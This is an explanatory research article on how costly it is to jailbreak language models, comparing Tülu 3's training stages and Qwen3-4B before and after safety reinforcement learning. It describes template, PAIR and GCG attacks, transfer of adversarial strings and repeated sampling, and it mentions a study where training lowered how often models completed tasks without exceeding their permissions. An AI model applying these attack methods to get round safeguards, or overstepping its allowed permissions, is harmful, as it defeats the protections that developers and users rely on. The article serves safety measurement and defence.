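# Do Alignment Training and Larger Models Make Language Models More Costly to Jailbreak?

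## How the cost of a jailbreak is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a fraud or a weapon. Attackers look for wordings or strings of characters that work, and developers can try to make this harder by training the model further or building a larger one. Whether either step raises the cost of a jailbreak depends on how cost is measured. Published studies have used at least four measures: attempts, computation, money and experts' working time.

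### How a model comes to refuse

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It hasn't been trained to refuse, so it responds to a harmful request by continuing the text, and the continuation may well be an answer. The model learns to refuse mostly during post-training, the further training that turns it into an assistant. Post-training now typically combines three methods, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting a model's training data.

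In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO does not need a reward model, a second network trained to score answers the way people rank them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a reward determines which kinds become more common. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Safety RL uses a reward that depends on safe answers to harmful or adversarial prompts.

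Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, sums up the role of each training stage: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment. That list omits refusal, and how much of it a stage teaches depends on the data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published the complete recipe for a family of open models, so anyone can count the safety prompts used to train them. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in the SFT data fall under safety and non-compliance, as do about 64,000 of the 425,000 prompts in the DPO pool. The RLVR data consist of mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and contain no safety prompts.

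So "more alignment training" can mean different kinds of training as well as larger amounts. A model at the end of the pipeline has had more training than one in the middle, but perhaps no more training in refusal. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares saved versions of open models from stage to stage, lists Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a further alignment stage. It also lists a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning.

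### Three classes of attack

An attempt here is one round of an attack: the attacker sends a prompt, the model answers, and a judge (a person or another model) decides whether the answer is harmful. Attacks differ greatly in the resources each round uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) itemises these resources for one example from each of three classes of attack.

A template attack wraps the request in a ready-made framing. The paper's version picks one of eight framings at random. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access, and each round requires one answer from the model and one verdict on that answer.

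A refinement attack adds a second language model, which reads the failed prompt and the refusal, then writes a new prompt. PAIR is the standard example. The attacker needs the same access as for a template attack, but the cost also includes everything the second model reads and writes.

A gradient attack needs the target model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. It uses them to search for a string of tokens that makes a compliant answer likely when added to the request. In each round of GCG, the standard example, the search identifies promising changes to the string, tests 128 candidates and keeps the best. An attacker without the weights can run the search on an open model and send the resulting string to the target, which researchers call transfer. The compute needed for the search then depends on the size of the open model.

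### What a success rate leaves out

Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works within a stated budget of attempts. This rate does not show how many attempts each success took. Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate this with two models that are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both models score 100%.

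Comparisons across studies are worse, because the budgets differ too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the usual name is misleading: the rate counts goals met, not attacks that worked. They take apart a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which a new method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model. The new method drew 392 answers per request and kept the most harmful-looking one. GCG ran for 500 steps and then got a single answer. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability

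1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and with *p* at just 1% and *n* at 392 that comes to 98%. The two percentages measured different things.

The same formula shows why the average chance of success per try is a poor guide to how many tries an attacker will need. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of complying on each try at any request, and another always complies with a tenth of requests and never with the rest. Both have a one-try success rate of 10%, but after ten tries the first model's rate is 65% and the second's is still 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they sampled repeated answers from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. As they increased the randomness of word choice, the one-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range of settings, but the rate over 49 tries rose because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

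The size of the budget can also change which attack ranks higher. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks under equal budgets. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, a refinement attack called TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for simply repeating the request with random alterations. After a hundred calls, repetition was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

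The measurement also depends on how accurately the judge labels responses. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each yield half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both still produces measured rates of 60% and 46%, because it overcounts successes on one and undercounts them on the other. In a test that stops at the first success, false positives accumulate with each attempt. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of refusals, independently each time, a model that refuses all ten attempts at every request would be recorded as jailbroken on 40% of requests, and would appear easier to jailbreak than it is.

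### The work factor

Computer security has an older measure, the work factor, which is the effort it takes to break a system. A password of four lower-case letters, for example, has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible combinations, which is a lot to type by hand but few for a computer to try. A work factor therefore means little unless the attacker is specified. The IADC Lexicon's entry *Work Factor*, a drilling-industry glossary's adaptation of a US government definition, includes this condition by referring to an adversary "with specified expertise and resources".

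Work factor fits jailbreaks only in part. Smith (2012) recalls that the compilers of a 1975 list of security design principles doubted whether it suited computers, since intruders of the time often got in by finding a flaw rather than through a countable series of trials. Security practice has since applied the idea more widely, though Smith warns that work factors for different kinds of weakness often can't be compared. The attempts in a given jailbreak attack can be counted, but somebody may think of a better attack next month. Any measured cost is therefore the cost of the best attack tried so far, which is an upper bound on what an attacker needs to spend. That bound can be loose. Nasr and colleagues, cited in *Risk Under Pressure*, fitted attacks to each of twelve published defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, where the original tests had reported almost no failures.

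### The price of one attempt

For a given attack, the cost splits into two factors:

cost of attack = price of one attempt × number of attempts

The number of attempts has to be measured by experiment, but the computation involved can be calculated. A model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens performs about 2 × *N* × *L* floating-point operations in a forward pass, the ordinary calculation that turns input into output. The factor of 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model, explains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source for the rule, adds a term for context length. This term is small as long as the context is well under twelve times the width of the model's internal vectors. For a width of 4,096, that means well under 49,000 tokens, a length that only attacks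 with very long prompts approach.

Gradients cost more. Running the calculation backwards to obtain them takes about twice the work of a forward pass, and Ehghaghi and colleagues add half as much again for GCG's extra bookkeeping, which makes three passes. The 128 candidates need a forward pass each. One step therefore costs 128 + 3 = 131 passes before the model has written a word of its answer. (Putting the 3 at 2 or 4 instead changes the total for a large model by about 1%.)

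In an example with round numbers, the target, the judge and the attacker's helper model each have 8 billion parameters. The target writes 250 tokens, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. The judge reads 2,000 tokens, which takes 32 TFLOPs, and the helper handles 1,000 tokens, which takes 16 TFLOPs. The gradient search runs over a 100-token text, so each pass takes 1.6 TFLOPs and 131 passes take about 210 TFLOPs. The last column repeats the calculation for a target ten times as large, with the judge and the helper unchanged.

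| One attempt | Target at 8 billion parameters | Target at 80 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Template: answer + judge | 4 + 32 = 36 TFLOPs | 40 + 32 = 72 TFLOPs |
| Refinement: answer + judge + helper | 4 + 32 + 16 = 52 TFLOPs | 40 + 32 + 16 = 88 TFLOPs |
| Gradient: answer + judge + search | 4 + 32 + 210 = 246 TFLOPs | 40 + 32 + 2,096 = 2,168 TFLOPs |

The automatic judge accounts for most of the cost of low-cost attacks. A gradient step costs about seven times as much as a template attempt when the judge is included, and more than fifty times as much when it is excluded. Researchers need the judge to score thousands of answers, but an attacker who wants one answer can read it themselves.

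The right-hand column matters more for the question of size. Gradient attempts on the larger model take almost nine times as much compute, and template attempts twice as much, purely because the network is bigger, even if it resists no better. A study that reports only total TFLOPs will therefore show larger models as harder to break, especially by gradient attacks, even if the number of attempts stays the same. The defender also needs more compute, because the same factor of ten applies to every answer the larger model writes for its ordinary users, who vastly outnumber the attackers.

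These calculations only illustrate the formula. They give higher totals than some of those Ehghaghi and colleagues report, so the published totals are safer to compare with one another than with hand calculations. In the study's runs on one data-centre graphics card, the template and refinement attacks took half an hour to an hour to process 200 requests with up to ten attempts each, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took three to ten hours, or one to three minutes per request. If the card rents for a dollar an hour, the most expensive of these attacks costs five cents a request, so "more costly" here describes relative cost.

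### Two summary figures

*Risk Under Pressure* replaces the single success rate with a curve that plots risk, the share of requests for which the attack has succeeded, against the computation used per request. Two numbers summarise the curve.

Compute to 50% risk is the average computation an attack has used per request when its success rate first reaches 50%. A higher value is better for the defender. Suppose each attempt uses 40 TFLOPs, and the attack has succeeded on 30% of requests after the first attempt and 50% after the second. Every request needs the first attempt, but only the remaining 70% need a second, which adds 28 TFLOPs to the average. Compute to 50% risk is therefore 68 TFLOPs. If the attack doesn't reach 50% within ten attempts, the study records the value as infinity, even though more attempts might have reached it.

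Average efficiency covers the whole curve, and lower is better for the defender. The study defines it as the area under the curve divided by the computation at the end of the curve. In the example, this is 28.2 / 88, or 0.32. The result is an average risk, so it lies between 0 and 1. The study's results table, however, gives risk per TFLOP, which requires dividing by computation again. This gives 0.32 / 88, or 0.0036 per TFLOP. Average efficiency is useful for comparing attacks that never reach 50% risk. Compute to 50% risk is infinite for all of them, even if one reaches 45% with little computation and another reaches only 5% with a lot.

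Both figures include the price of each attempt, so they have the same problem with model size. A larger model can score better on either one even if jailbreaking it takes the same number of attempts.

### Attempts, computation, money and hours

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Rounds of prompt, answer and verdict | The price of a round, and work on the attacker's own machines |
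| TFLOPs | Arithmetic in all the models involved | Skill, and the risk of losing access |
| Dollars | Fees for queries, or rent for hardware | Skill, and any change in the price list |
| Expert hours | The human search for an attack that works | Computation, and differences between experts |

Ehghaghi et al. defend TFLOPs as a common unit because the count does not depend on the graphics card or how well the software is tuned, and it can be converted into energy, time and money. He et al. object that nobody outside the company knows how much computation a closed model uses per answer, and that attacks using equal computation can carry very different risks of detection. A company that sees a stream of adversarial prompts may slow the account down or close it, so the scarce resource is calls to the target, which anyone can count. In the round numbers above, seven template attempts use about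 as much computation as one gradient step. Against a hosted model, those attempts also give the company seven chances to detect the attack, while a gradient step on a stand-in model gives it none. The objection seems right for hosted models but irrelevant to open ones, which an attacker can download and query without a company cutting off access. Counting calls also misses the computation used by an attack that makes few calls to the target but relies heavily on a helper model.

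Money and hours are most useful as measures when the attacker wants a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The attacker pays for the search once and can then reuse the jailbreak for almost nothing, so cost per request is no longer the natural measure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of hosted models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the dollars needed to find one universal jailbreak by random search. They also found far more of these jailbreaks when experts chose the combinations to try, a difference that a count of queries would not capture.

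None of the four units measures how useful the answer is to the attacker. Under all four, a vague answer that passes the judge counts the same as a detailed, correct one, a limitation that Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge in their own figures. This matters particularly for larger models, because if their answers are more useful, an attacker may still gain more by jailbreaking them despite the higher cost.

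### What "reliably" requires

More training or a larger model reliably raises the cost of a jailbreak only if the cost rises at every stage of training and with every increase in size. The cost must also rise for every class of attack, including the least costly one.

The cost of a jailbreak is the minimum over the available attacks, not the average, because the attacker can choose among them. This makes for a demanding test, but it follows from two textbook principles that Smith cites, "easiest penetration" and "weakest link". Suppose a template attack on the 8-billion-parameter model needs three attempts, using 108 TFLOPs, and a gradient attack needs four, using 984. If training makes the gradient attack take ten times as long, that attack uses 9,840 TFLOPs, but the attacker can still succeed with 108. The attack that needs the least compute may simply be to repeat a harmful request. Chouldechova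 and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 unaltered, up to fifty times each with the randomness turned up, and got at least one compliant answer on 83% of them, though they note that some of the prompts were fairly harmless.

A more practical reason to require that cost rise at every training stage is that developers usually release the last version in the pipeline. If cost rises at one stage and falls at the next, the amount of training doesn't show whether the released model has become more or less costly to jailbreak. For larger models, the number of attempts must also rise along with the TFLOPs. Otherwise, the extra cost comes only from running a bigger network, which the defender has to run too.

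## Four training stages of one model: Tülu 3

Tülu 3's developers published the model after every training stage, so researchers can compare how much computation a jailbreak takes from one stage to the next. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions with 8 billion parameters: the base model (Meta's Llama 3.1), the version after SFT, the version after DPO, and the finished model, which has also had RLVR. Since all four are the same size, an attempt takes roughly the same computation on each, and differences in total computation come mostly from the number of attempts.

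The harmful requests came from two public test sets, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The researchers ran the template attack, PAIR and GCG on every request, with at most ten attempts each, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. Another 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 Instruct, judged the answers, and an attack stopped at the first answer judged unsafe.

### The cost at each stage

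These are the HarmBench results. Compute to 50% risk is in TFLOPs, and the success rates are for ten attempts.

| Attack and measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template: compute to 50% risk | 9.2 | 52.4 | 40.9 | 25.7 |
| Template: success rate | 100% | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| PAIR: compute to 50% risk | 11.2 | not reached | 79.9 | 72.4 |
| PAIR: success rate | 100% | 42% | 75% | 79% |
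| GCG: compute to 50% risk | 59.3 | not reached | 521.2 | 503.6 |
| GCG: success rate | 100% | 31% | 52% | 54% |

The base column hardly measures an attack. Every attack starts with the request itself (GCG adds some filler), and the study's efficiency figures imply that the base model complied with nearly every request on the first attempt. The 9.2 TFLOPs is therefore about the compute needed to make a request once.

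SFT raised the cost of the template attack to 5.7 times the base model's and kept the success rates of the other two attacks below half. The template cost then fell to 2.8 times the base model's in the finished model, about half its level after SFT. The template rows matter most because templates have the lowest cost of the three attacks at every stage.

RLVR's share of the later loss is less clear than it appears in the table. Under templates, the drop from DPO to RLVR is far outside the margins of error (40.9 ± 2.2 against 25.7 ± 1.4 TFLOPs). Under PAIR the two intervals just touch, and under GCG they overlap almost entirely. On JailbreakBench the order reverses under GCG, with DPO at 482.9 TFLOPs and RLVR at 494.1. Ehghaghi and colleagues call those 11 extra TFLOPs a notably higher barrier, but with margins of 24 and 20 they look like noise. The template result repeats on JailbreakBench,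 at 51.8, 37.1 and 27.3 TFLOPs for the three aligned versions, though this isn't fully independent confirmation because JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench. The margins cover only the randomness of the attacks. Each stage was trained once, in one family of models, and a second run of the same recipe might have come out differently.

"Not reached" means not reached within ten attempts, which is very few for GCG. The attack starts from a string of 20 filler tokens and changes one per step, so by the tenth attempt it has replaced at most nine of them. GCG ran for 500 steps in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. The SFT version's result therefore doesn't show that it is immune to gradient attacks.

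The 50% threshold also exaggerates some gaps and could easily have exaggerated others. GCG's change from "not reached" to 521.2 against the DPO version reflects a rise in success rate from 31% to 52%. The template attack on the SFT version ended at exactly 50%, so a slightly lower rate would have changed its 52.4 to "not reached". Average efficiency doesn't depend on the threshold. GCG produced twice as much risk per TFLOP against the DPO version as against the SFT version, PAIR 1.7 times as much and templates 1.2 times as much. Against the finished model, templates produced 2.1 times as much as against the SFT version.

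### The developers' own safety scores

Lambert and colleagues had already seen a decline when they built the model. They took one answer to each fixed prompt in six safety benchmarks and used a classifier called WildGuard to determine whether it was a refusal. This table gives the percentage of prompts that the 8-billion-parameter versions handled correctly on four of the benchmarks, and the average over all six.

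| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now (ready-made jailbreaks) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreak (adversarial prompts) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts and harmless lookalikes) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Average of all six | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The model still refused undisguised harmful requests. Most of the decline was on prompts that wrap the request in a jailbreak, and it was largest for ready-made jailbreaks, which fits the template results. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with averages of 94.4, 89.0 and 88.3. At 405 billion parameters, the average fell less and partly recovered after RLVR (87.7, 85.5, 86.7).

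A model can also score well on refusal tests by refusing harmless requests. XSTest roughly checks for this with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as questions that use violent words figuratively. Accuracy rose in the stages after SFT even as the model refused fewer harmful requests on other tests, so the SFT version probably refused more harmless ones. But the net gain from SFT to the finished model was only about 13 prompts out of 450, while the share of ready-made jailbreaks refused fell by 26 percentage points. Excess caution may explain some of the SFT version's lead, but it can't explain most of it.

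### Preference data without a harm score

SFT made the model robust because its safety data included many adversarial prompts, so the model had already trained on jailbreaks before it was tested on them. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety data out, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while scores on most other skills barely changed.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the loss after DPO to overfitting to a fixed set of preference pairs with few adversarial prompts. The training recipe partly supports this explanation. The final preference set for this model has 271,409 pairs from seven sources, none of which is a dedicated safety set. Harmful requests came mainly from the roughly 116,000 pairs built on prompts from the SFT stage.

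The way the developers chose the preferred answers looks like a bigger problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on harm, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. The honesty guideline lists refusing to answer as a sign of uncertainty and gives a refusal 3 out of 5. A fluent, compliant answer to a harmful request could therefore score higher than a refusal, and DPO would then make compliance more likely. GPT-4o may often have rated the refusal higher anyway. The pairs are public, so anyone could count how often it did.

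### A reward that ignores refusals

RLVR gave the model 10 points for an answer that passed a program's check and nothing otherwise. The developers then picked the saved version that did best on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. Neither the reward nor the choice depended on refusals, so the model could stop refusing some requests without lowering its score.

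That explains why nothing stopped a decline, but not what caused it, or why templates gained so much more than the other attacks. One possible cause is that training made the model more obedient. In half of its 29,946 prompts, RLVR rewards the model for satisfying constraints on the form of its answer, and several of the template framings work by dictating that form. The evidence is mixed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, IFEval scores rose from 72.8 to 81.1 to 82.4 as resistance to ready-made jailbreaks fell. At 405 billion parameters, the developers dropped the constraint prompts from RLVR and safety rose slightly, though that run lasted only 75 steps. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO cut the score on ready-made jailbreaks from 93.7 to 69.0 while IFEval moved by half a point, so obedience, at least as IFEval measures it, can't fully explain the decline.

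### Refusals a few tokens deep

A third explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) links several kinds of attack to this weakness, with evidence from Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. If an attacker can get it to open with agreement instead, the training does much less to stop it from continuing.

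Later work suggests this depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed harmful answers at each token. Between the 20th and the 100th token, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a model writes a harmful answer, its internal activations show increasingly clear signs that the answer is harmful, so the information it would need to stop is available.

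Later training could easily undo shallow refusals, since only a few probabilities would have to shift. In Tülu 3, this explanation fits DPO better than RLVR. GCG tries to make the model open with agreement, so it should succeed more often when the opening refusal weakens. Its success rate rose from 31% to 52% after DPO but hardly changed after RLVR, so something else probably made the templates so much more effective at that stage.

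### Does RLVR have to erode safety?

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make well-judged refusals a lower priority, citing a position paper by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In contrast, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that RLVR can leave safety unchanged, and they give a condition under which it must.

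Their argument treats training as a reweighting. For a given prompt, the starting model has various ways of answering. RLVR multiplies the probability of each by a weight *w* = exp(*g*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here *g* is the chance that this way of answering earns the reward, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *s* is the chance that the answer is safe, then

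change in safety = Cov(*s*, *w*) / E[*w*]

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's answers. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If the reward is zero whatever the model writes, every response has the same weight and the refusal rate stays at 90%. Now suppose the request also specifies a format, and compliant answers follow it and get a reward of 1, while refusals get 0. With β at 0.5, compliance has a weight of e², or about 7.4, and refusal has a weight of 1, so the refusal rate drops to 55%.

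The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on independence, which is a reasonable assumption for mathematics problems, where hardly any answer is harmful, but a poor one wherever refusing forfeits a reward. The theorem also doesn't cover what usually happens to harmful requests in ordinary training. They usually aren't among the RLVR prompts, so neither the reward nor the penalty acts on them directly, and the effect on them depends on how training on other prompts carries over. Cho and colleagues add a worst-case limit for when independence fails, but it can be too loose to rule anything out. If training takes a model from 10% correct answers on a prompt to nearly 100%, the limit allows safety to change by 3, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

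Their experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the share of harmful answers was 3.2 percentage points lower after RLVR than in the starting models, and 24.8 points higher after SFT on worked mathematics solutions. SFT was the stage that made Tülu 3 safer, but it included safety data, and these results show that SFT can also make a model less safe.

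The first figure is less reassuring for a model like Tülu 3, because some of the starting models were already unsafe. One of them, a base model specialised in mathematics, gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest prompt set before RLVR and 52.6% or 38.0% after it, depending on the training run. Three other models, like Tülu 3, had already learned to follow instructions and refuse before RLVR began. Their share of harmful answers on the same prompt set rose from 14.3% to 14.9%, from 14.3% to 17.1%, and from 9.9% to 15.7%. On the smaller sets, the share rose in some cases and fell in others.

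Cho and colleagues also asked their harmful questions without any jailbreak. On that kind of test, Tülu 3 didn't deteriorate under RLVR either. Its HarmBench score went from 94.4 to 94.7. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a model can keep refusing plain requests while becoming easier to persuade, and the cost of a jailbreak reflects only how easily the model is persuaded.

Two other studies suggest that changing the reward could help. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks with limited permissions, a problem that differs from refusal but has the same structure. The starting model finished the task without overstepping in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the task lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also penalized violations raised it to 91.7%. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards refusal directly, using a program to check whether the model refused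 and compare the result with a label saying whether the prompt was harmful. RLVR therefore doesn't have to erode safety, but a reward that leaves out refusals doesn't protect against that erosion. Including safety in the reward isn't a complete remedy, since a Qwen3 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested became easier to break with GCG after safety RL.

### How far to trust the judge

All the costs in the first table depend on classifications by one small judge model. It received only the first 1,000 characters of the prompt and the first 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) of the answer. If a template's framing runs longer than 1,000 characters, the judge's input may not include the request.

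The judge also compared the answer with the rewritten prompt rather than the attacker's original request. In one of the study's examples, PAIR started from a request for help with downloading pirated files undetected. After nine rewrites the prompt was about sharing open-source software, the SFT version answered it with ordinary instructions, and the judge counted this as a successful jailbreak. Such errors favour models that refuse too much, because a more helpful model will answer more of the harmless rewrites. They may account for part of the SFT version's lead under PAIR. Templates keep the original request, so this drift can't explain the template results.

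*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examines how automated judges perform when the attack, the model under attack or the type of request changes, and concludes that they fail to measure robustness reliably. It also warns that false positives build up over many attempts. Both problems could affect the Tülu 3 comparison, which uses three attacks, four versions of the model and up to ten attempts per request. If the judge is more lenient towards one version's style of answering, that will look like a difference in robustness.

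The ranking of the stages has some independent support. WildGuard, a different judge, scored one answer to each of a different set of prompts, and its results also put SFT first, DPO second and RLVR last. The TFLOP figures have no such check, and a judge with a different error rate would change all of them by stopping the attacks earlier or later.

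## Reinforcement learning for safety: Qwen3-4B and its SafeRL version

Tülu 3's reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics and exact formatting, and template attacks on the model came to require less effort. Alibaba's Qwen team instead designed a reward for safety. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, further on harmful prompts to make Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested both versions with the same attacks, budget and judge they used on Tülu 3. The extra training considerably increased the effort needed for refinement attacks and slightly increased it for template attacks, but it made gradient attacks much more successful.

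### What the training rewarded

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training with two rewards. Both rely on Qwen3Guard, a model that labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial and detects refusals. The simpler reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both Qwen3-4B's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%.

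To prevent this, the team designed a hybrid reward that adds a helpfulness score from another model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | Helpfulness score, but at most −10 |
| Refusal | Helpfulness score, but at most −5 |
| Anything else | Helpfulness score |

The team took only harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, some plain and some disguised. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced this public dataset, which is built from jailbreak tactics found in real use. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team kept the prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers. That left 13,700 prompts for the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, and 6,700 for its non-thinking mode. The filter removed requests that the model answered safely all eight times, but also attacks that worked every time.

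Over-refusal usually means refusing harmless requests, but every training prompt here was harmful, so the penalty fell on refusals of harmful requests. The highest-scoring response engages with the request and stays safe, perhaps by explaining the danger or suggesting a legal alternative. Suppose such a response scores 0, and the model's attempt at one turns out unsafe with probability *q*. Attempting it scores −10*q* on average and refusing scores −5, so attempting scores higher whenever *q* is below one half. Training should also lower *q*, but the reward discourages opening with a refusal.

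In the team's own test on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set, WildGuard rated 98.1% of SafeRL's responses safe in non-thinking mode, up from 64.7% for the original Qwen3-4B. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, though the team doesn't specify whether that covers all the test prompts or only the 210 harmless ones. A second judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, rated 86.5% of SafeRL's responses safe, up from 47.5%. That leaves 13.5% unsafe, about seven times WildGuard's 1.9%. The two judges' safe ratings nearly match for the version that refuses everything, at 100% and 99.7%, presumably because a flat refusal is easy to grade.

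### An aligned model as the baseline

Ehghaghi and colleagues call Qwen3-4B the base model and describe it as unaligned, but it has already had post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models learn from the larger ones instead of going through the full four-stage process. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), they do so through supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes an answer and learns to match the larger model's predictions for it. Qwen3-4B seems to have learned to refuse harmful requests from the larger models as well. *EOPSA*, a study of safety training methods by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), found that it responded safely to 79% of HarmBench's requests with no further training.

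The comparison therefore measures what safety RL adds to a model that already refuses most plain harmful requests. It can't show that RL itself caused any difference, because there is no version of Qwen3-4B trained on the same prompts with a different method.

### Cost before and after safety RL

Compute to 50% risk is in TFLOPs, and success rates are for ten attempts.

| Attack and measure | HarmBench: Qwen3-4B | HarmBench: SafeRL | JailbreakBench: Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench: SafeRL |
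|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR: compute to 50% risk | 31.3 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| PAIR: success rate | 98% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Template: compute to 50% risk | 21.2 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 29.4 |
| Template: success rate | 86% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| GCG: compute to 50% risk | not reached | 189.0 | not reached | 233.3 |
| GCG: success rate | 36% | 67% | 28% | 63% |

The SafeRL version's clearest gain over Qwen3-4B is against PAIR. On HarmBench, the cost of jailbreaking rose by 43%, and the share of requests for which all ten attempts failed rose from 2% to 25%.

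Template attacks took 16% more compute to succeed against the SafeRL version, and the change in their success rate after ten attempts was within the margins of error. The 16% may overstate the gain. A model that explains and redirects probably writes longer answers than one that refuses in a sentence, so each attempt takes more compute. The whole difference is 3.3 TFLOPs, so some of it could come from longer answers rather than extra attempts.

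Templates took the least compute of any attack on both versions, so the minimum needed for a jailbreak rose only from 21.2 TFLOPs on Qwen3-4B to 24.5 on SafeRL. The GCG result doesn't lower this minimum, because 189.0 TFLOPs is still nearly eight times the template figure. It is worrying because the training team tested SafeRL on prompts from the same dataset used to train it, and that test didn't reveal the weakness.

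### Crossing curves under refinement

Under PAIR, Qwen3-4B was the safer model at small budgets and SafeRL at larger ones. SafeRL seems to take fewer tries to jailbreak on some requests and more on the rest. Safety RL may have made the model slightly easier to jailbreak for an attacker who gives up after a try or two, and harder only for a persistent one.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report the crossing but don't explain it. The refusal penalty may be the cause, because a flat refusal gives the judge nothing to mark as harmful, whereas a response that engages with a harmful request may include something harmful or appear to. Rewriting the request would then help the attacker less than it did before SafeRL training, because that training included disguised requests. The template results don't fit this explanation neatly. Template attacks start with the same plain request as PAIR, yet SafeRL's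 risk was lower than Qwen3-4B's throughout. Its early weakness under PAIR must therefore come from the first rewrites, unless it's noise.

### Why gradient attacks became easier

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to a mismatch between training and test. SafeRL was trained on natural-language jailbreaks, which look nothing like GCG's strings. This is a good reason to expect no improvement, but it doesn't explain why the model got worse. Qwen3-4B presumably hadn't been trained on such strings either, and GCG succeeded against it only 36% of the time.

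As with Tülu 3, ten attempts allowed very little gradient search, and at the first attempt the string is still only filler. Ehghaghi and colleagues write that SafeRL had a higher risk than Qwen3-4B at every level of compute. If that includes the first attempt, part of the difference in risk existed before the search had changed the string.

The refusal penalty is again a possible cause. GCG tries to change how an answer opens, which is easier if the model has already learned not to open with a refusal. The judge may add to the effect if it misclassifies as harmful some of SafeRL's safe answers that engage with the request.

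Neither explanation fully holds for other training methods. Liu and colleagues attacked five versions of Qwen3-4B with 100 harmful prompts and recorded the percentage on which the model resisted.

| Version | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 72 | 79 |
| STAR-1 (SFT on safety examples) | 97 | 55 |
| OPSA (on-policy self-distillation) | 98 | 63 |
| ThinkSafe (offline distillation) | 95 | 88 |
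| EOPSA (self-distillation on selected tokens) | 100 | 83 |

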